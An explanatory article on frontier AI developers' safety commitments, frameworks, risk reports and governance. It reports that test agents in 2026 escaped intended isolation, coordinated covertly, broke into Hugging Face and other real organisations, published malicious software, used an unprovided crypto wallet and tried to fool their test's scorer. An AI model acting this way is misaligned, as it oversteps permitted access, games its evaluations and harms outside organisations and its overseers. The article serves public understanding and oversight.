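# Self-governance and government oversight commitments of frontier AI developers

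## What AI developers say they are responsible for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly a company called xAI. Nvidia mainly makes the chips the others use to train their models, but it has signed the same pledge to the US government and so shares some of their promises.

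Frontier AI developers largely decide for themselves how to train, test and safeguard their models. Each has said in some form that safety is part of its job. Most of their commitments are voluntary, meaning they are public promises that no law requires and that carry no set penalty if broken. The value of these promises became a practical question in 2026, when four of the companies admitted that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests.

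### The responsibilities the companies claim

Developers' most familiar claim is that they will stop people from misusing their models to do harm. The usual examples are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. To prevent misuse, developers use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Anthropic also publishes accounts of the misuse it catches. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

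Developers also say they must keep control of the models themselves. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, running programs and visiting websites. An agent can do damage that no customer asked for. Researchers call it misalignment when a model acts in ways that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

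Another responsibility is informing the public. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always worked to do this, and pointed to the company's August 2026 risk report, which it published with redactions. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. On 16 September, OpenAI promised to disclose unauthorised actions by its models, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

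Finally, most of the companies say they will let outsiders check their work. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Without such checks, readers of a risk report have to take the developer's word for what the evidence shows.

### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

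OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both barriers. According to the best outside count, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mostly looking for ways to fool the program that scored their test.

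OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the episode a "warning shot" and admitted that the agents had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure too. It also admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

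OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation. The company also invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 4 August, the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. California opened an investigation in September.

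OpenAI (2026) said in July that its agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services during the same attack. Associated Press reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company disclosed in late September that agents had interacted with several of these websites in unexpected ways. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

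OpenAI's first admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

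In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. On 9 September it retracted that description, saying that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and announced that METR would investigate all four. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows how much outsiders depend on the developer, because in July nobody outside the company had the transcripts needed to point out that it had got the central question wrong.

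Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular had run that test as well. Meta said it was investigating and would issue a report. Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case and using login details from public repositories in the other two. Irregular, which had also run those tests, said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. If Google was among them, about seven weeks passed before it spoke publicly, when *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

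Britain's AI Security Institute said on 4 August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken harmful, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its tests. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and contained the incident within about an hour of finding it.

### How each company describes its part

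The companies' statements from these months use similar words to acknowledge rather different things. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote of its "responsibility to identify and prepare for risks from increasingly capable AI systems". By September it had gone further, writing that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

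Anthropic wrote on 30 July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside firm had built the test environment. A week later, Meta said the cause was a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said on 18 September that "safe development of powerful AI models is critical". Google added that the break-ins had caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

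Google and Anthropic described very similar events. Both involved the same tester and the same open connection, and in both a fictional target shared its name with a real business. In Google's favour, the company said Gemini stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies, whereas one of the Claude models recognised a real target and continued. But Anthropic's first verdict was close to Google's, and changed only after six weeks of work on the transcripts.

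Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House on 29 September, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." The same day, SpaceX's AI division joined Nvidia and four others in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls and auditing. Basu (2026) lists the division under its old name, xAI, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

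### What stands behind a commitment

Nobody could sue Huang over that sentence, or even show that Nvidia had broken it. Other commitments have stronger backing, and the table lists five kinds of them, from the weakest backing to the strongest.

| Kind of commitment | Who can check it | Who can change it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's statement | Anyone, but only against what the company makes public | The leader, at any time | Criticism, and perhaps a loss of trust among staff and customers |
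| A published company policy | The company's own committees; outsiders only through what it publishes | The company | Whatever the company decides, unless a law attaches consequences |
| A pledge to a government | The government, as far as the company shares information | The signatories | Political displeasure, but no set penalty |
| A contract with an assessor | The assessor, within the agreed scope | The company and the assessor together | The assessor can object, withdraw or go to court; the public usually has no claim |
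| A legal duty | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, who can demand documents | Lawmakers | Investigation, lawsuits, court orders or fines |

OpenAI, for example, has published a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would review the incident under that framework with two of its own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The White House accord brings in a second party, but it is only, as President Trump put it, "morally binding".

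Contract terms largely determine what outside assessors can examine and publish. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so they could not judge how well its managers had responded. OpenAI could also redact from their public report any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, though Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR is wider. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual agreement, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information.

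Legal duties have the most force, but only over the events that the law describes. The European Union's code of practice for AI providers gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to officials, not the public, and that some misalignment fits none of the categories. For instance, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with their own posts, which breached no security and did no measurable harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events either.

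Older and more general laws may reach further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and sued the company on 16 November. The state called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the claims. If the allegation about misleading the public succeeds, companies could be held legally liable for their voluntary statements about safety.

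A promise can also change from one kind to another. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators. Later that month, the White House accord called for outside evaluators across the industry. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he was asking lawmakers to include them in legislation.

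## How company safety frameworks work

Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are the most detailed of these commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as it was then called. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

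### The decision rule

In a safety framework, a company promises to put certain protections in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. One of the most common of these abilities is helping with biological weapons. The company makes the promise before it knows what its next model can do.

A company begins by naming threats, which are plausible ways its model could lead to severe harm. METR found that most policies name help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

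Next the company defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model crossing the threshold.

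Staff then test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and scored it on a public set of biology tasks. Such tests are informative only if the testers draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its early evaluations had skipped basic techniques, such as letting a model try a task several times and keeping the best result.

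No test reproduces the making of a weapon, so developers must use judgment to decide whether test results show that a model has reached a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model fell well short of a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

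If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), guard against misuse by customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Several companies describe their protection of weights using a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels are meant to stop stronger attackers.

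Finally, the company decides how the model may be used. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities fell far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Internal deployment, meaning use of the model inside the company that built it, needs a separate decision because a model can do damage there before any customer uses it. The company then publishes some of its evidence, often in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release.

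The advantage of this procedure is that a company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished and valuable product. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests, and interprets the results, and it can also change the threshold.

### How the policies changed

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger (Centre for the Governance of AI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May 2024 with a framework covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish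 their own frameworks.

Early frameworks contained more numbers than later ones. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, 1% of computing power for elicitation, and a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months and dropped both figures, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how wide the margin should be. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But it is much easier to show that a company missed a three-month deadline than that it misjudged whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

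OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Under the updated framework, it may release a model that reaches the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement, with clearer guidance on what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the document's structure and its attention to misalignment inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because a company that has not set the required level beforehand can call almost any reduction in risk sufficient.

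Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The third version, from September 2025, added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and widened oversight of internal deployment, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed the promise to pause and separated what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Four more versions followed by July, bringing the total to nine in less than three years. Not all of the later versions loosened the policy. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to demand an external review of a risk report.

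### The policies now in force

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach. In the table, the rows for Meta and SpaceX's AI division describe the policies that METR compared in December 2025.

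| Developer and policy | Threats with thresholds | Form of the thresholds | Models not yet released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Mostly verbal descriptions, with some figures for automated research | Risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |
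| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Verbal descriptions of "High" and "Critical" levels | "Critical" models need safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Verbal descriptions of "Critical Capability Levels" | Covers internal deployment |
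| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical, by how far a model uniquely enables an attack | Development stops if the company cannot reduce a critical risk |
| SpaceX's AI division, *Risk Management Framework* | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Largely numerical scores on tests | No condition for halting development |

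Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks, although its own models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Its threshold for misaligned AI would not have covered those break-ins either, because it concerns models capable of sabotage that would permanently make a global catastrophe much more likely. An intrusion that a company can discover and repair falls far below that level. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but they define them by a model's capabilities, so a model can pass every step of such a framework and still act recklessly in a poorly isolated test environment.

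The companies also differ in how precisely they define danger. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a catastrophic weapon. The higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Meta's threshold is whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall short of it if another company's product already offered the same help.

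SpaceX's AI division relies more heavily on numerical thresholds, which outsiders could in principle check. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found no procedure linking a breach of these thresholds to a decision about release, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also found "gaping holes" in the division's tests, with no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

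Frameworks now cover more internal use, which is justified because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI. During development, OpenAI requires security controls for models that reach its High threshold and further safeguards for those that reach Critical. The institute nevertheless urged OpenAI to examine the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed. It could therefore use the model for up to 30 days after that finding before anyone outside the company learns of the danger.

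Google's newest framework requires stronger protection against theft for models that pose misuse risks, adding defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judged the new version an improvement overall but found its new governance section "thin" and its reliance on internal judgment largely unchanged. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute, which credited the company with explaining in more detail how it identifies threats.

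All twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of what changed by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see every change, but the company doesn't have to notify them in advance or give them a vote.

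### Risk reports and safety cases

A threshold is a yes-or-no test of a model's abilities. A risk report assesses more broadly how much danger a company's models pose, given what they can do, how they tend to behave and what protections surround them. Anthropic piloted the format in the summer of 2025 with a report on sabotage by its own models. It wrote another for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and later that month began requiring regular risk reports in its policy.

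Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must present the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and estimate the risk that remains. Anthropic must then explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also review earlier reports and disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in them. Abandoning a publicly described safeguard without disclosing it would therefore break the company's policy.

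Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full text, but the company narrowed access because some material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

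An outside review is required only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic has gone further than required, and METR has reviewed parts of both the February and August 2026 reports.

The model for this kind of document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long prepared them for regulators. Anthropic named safety cases as an inspiration when it revised its policy in 2024, and its current recommendations for the industry ask developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems will not contribute to catastrophe. The company acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good argument "may be very different from another's", and thinks the best remedy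 is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Nuclear regulators already do this, but frontier developers still mostly assess their own arguments.

Most evaluation has focused on whether a model is safe to release. A safety case for training would have to show that it is safe to keep making the model more capable, and to run it on the company's own computers while doing so. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is a step toward this, since it requires enough protection during development whether or not the company plans a release. The safety case would need to cover the training environment, the monitoring of the model's actions and the barriers between the model and the internet. OpenAI's precautions failed in these areas before the attack on Hugging Face.

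### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Developers have found it harder to set a threshold for the automation of AI research than for any other threat. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, every other danger could arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. Anthropic introduced a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. The lower threshold covered a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic has since removed the entry-level threshold from its policy.

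Under the current wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress. For that, the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise anticipate, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than, say, more staff or computers, and it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to still greater acceleration.

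Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of its training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year, and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Progress has doubled if the developer achieves the 81-fold gain in one year.

This threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in that year, equal to three years of algorithmic progress at a threefold annual rate (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic therefore warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity.

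Anthropic clarified this point in April 2026 because its February wording was ambiguous. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI, on the grounds that such a trend might continue rather than speed up. This reasoning is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing a large part of Anthropic's research without the threshold being met. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

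By the summer, the evidence was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*).

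Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the successive drafts. In the 2 November draft, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it concluded that it had met the threshold. It drew this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not from the behaviour of current ones. It also deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

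A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. There is also good reason to act on expectation, because by the time a speed-up shows in test results, the research behind it is finished and the warning comes late. However, outsiders can examine a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from describing some of the forecasts.

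Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company must complete ambitious research projects on security, which it had already launched by April. It must keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It must systematically assess its models' alignment, and its own testers must become better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for finding weaknesses. The company must describe its progress on all of this in risk reports, which at least one independent reviewer must examine. The policy sets no deadline for any of these goals.

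Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at the same threshold are much tougher. A developer should show that neither the best-resourced states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". However, if it has or is about to develop a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a comparable case. It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached that point, because the forecast is about unnamed future models. In November the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

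### How outsiders grade the frameworks

METR's comparison is the simplest of the systematic assessments. It records which policies contain each of nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
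| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of abilities in tests | 7 |

The company that later became SpaceX's AI division lacked the last three elements in the table. Across the companies, having safeguards was the most common commitment and fully testing models was the least common. The comparison records only whether a commitment is present, so a vague promise counts the same as an exact one. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

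A stricter method is to score how well each policy handles risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the companies' choices rather than the limits of the science. None of the twelve included the practices needed to earn the remaining 48%. The scores also cover only the written frameworks, which a company might not follow.

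The Future of Life Institute also tries to assess companies' conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public material and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. One domain covers safety frameworks, which the institute also graded in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

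| Developer | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI division) | D+ | D | F |

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose in the same period that it dropped its promise to pause. The experts accused the leading companies of moving the goalposts, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore the promise. Presumably the experts gave more weight to the new risk reports and outside reviews, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) drew a bleaker conclusion from the same index, that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable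 replacement.

The overall grades reflect harms, governance and openness as well as safety frameworks, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer. These indicators don't count toward the safety framework grades, so those grades are the better guide to the companies' safety policies.

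The institute mainly advised all five American developers to make their thresholds measurable or tie them to firm consequences. Anthropic had already explained in its policy why it was moving in the opposite direction. It wrote that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that a developer that paused alone could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. When it announced the rewrite in February, Anthropic (2026) said that it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Greater transparency helps outsiders see what the company has decided, but it doesn't give them a way to change the decision.

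## Who inside a company can stop a model

A safety framework works only if someone can and will apply it when a model is close to release. At most companies, the executives who approve a model's safety are also responsible for its commercial success. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body to counter that conflict of interest. Google, Meta and SpaceX leave the decision to management, and ultimately to founders who control the shareholder votes.

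### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, staff test a model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, then judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them and has the final say on releases, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

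The advisory group has this role under a policy that OpenAI can change. In May 2026 the company published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. The framework does not give the group the same responsibility, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI could therefore probably bypass the group without violating the framework, which is the document that California can enforce.

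OpenAI's board has used its greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, only once, when it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit if he didn't return, and he was back within days. Most of the old board then left, and more business-minded directors replaced them, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. The board had not been trying to stop a particular model, but the episode suggests that legal authority over an executive has little effect if the staff side with the executive.

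OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and the committee was weak at first. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was a member, Fortune (2024) reported, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That September, the board gave the committee authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

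### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pushed back. OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in charge of it. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

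The table lists the conditions most relevant to safety. They come from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Condition | What is publicly known about it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force, but most directors sit on both boards |
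| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter; OpenAI has not said which decisions count |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
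| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings | Kolter holds the post |
| By late October 2026, at least one more director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

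The committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so a vague threshold in the Preparedness Framework does not prevent it from acting. The rule about the mission also bars OpenAI's directors from considering the cost to shareholders when they decide on safety, whereas the directors of an ordinary company would have to justify that cost if they delayed a profitable product.

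These are also firmer than voluntary commitments, because OpenAI cannot end the Californian agreement alone, must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, and has agreed to let a San Francisco court settle disputes. But an attorney general has to find out about a breach before acting on it, and it is very hard to establish from outside whether directors thought about revenue when they approved a test.

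Critics doubted from the beginning that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has not said which models these were or how long the delays lasted, so the testimony could describe either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a serious confrontation.

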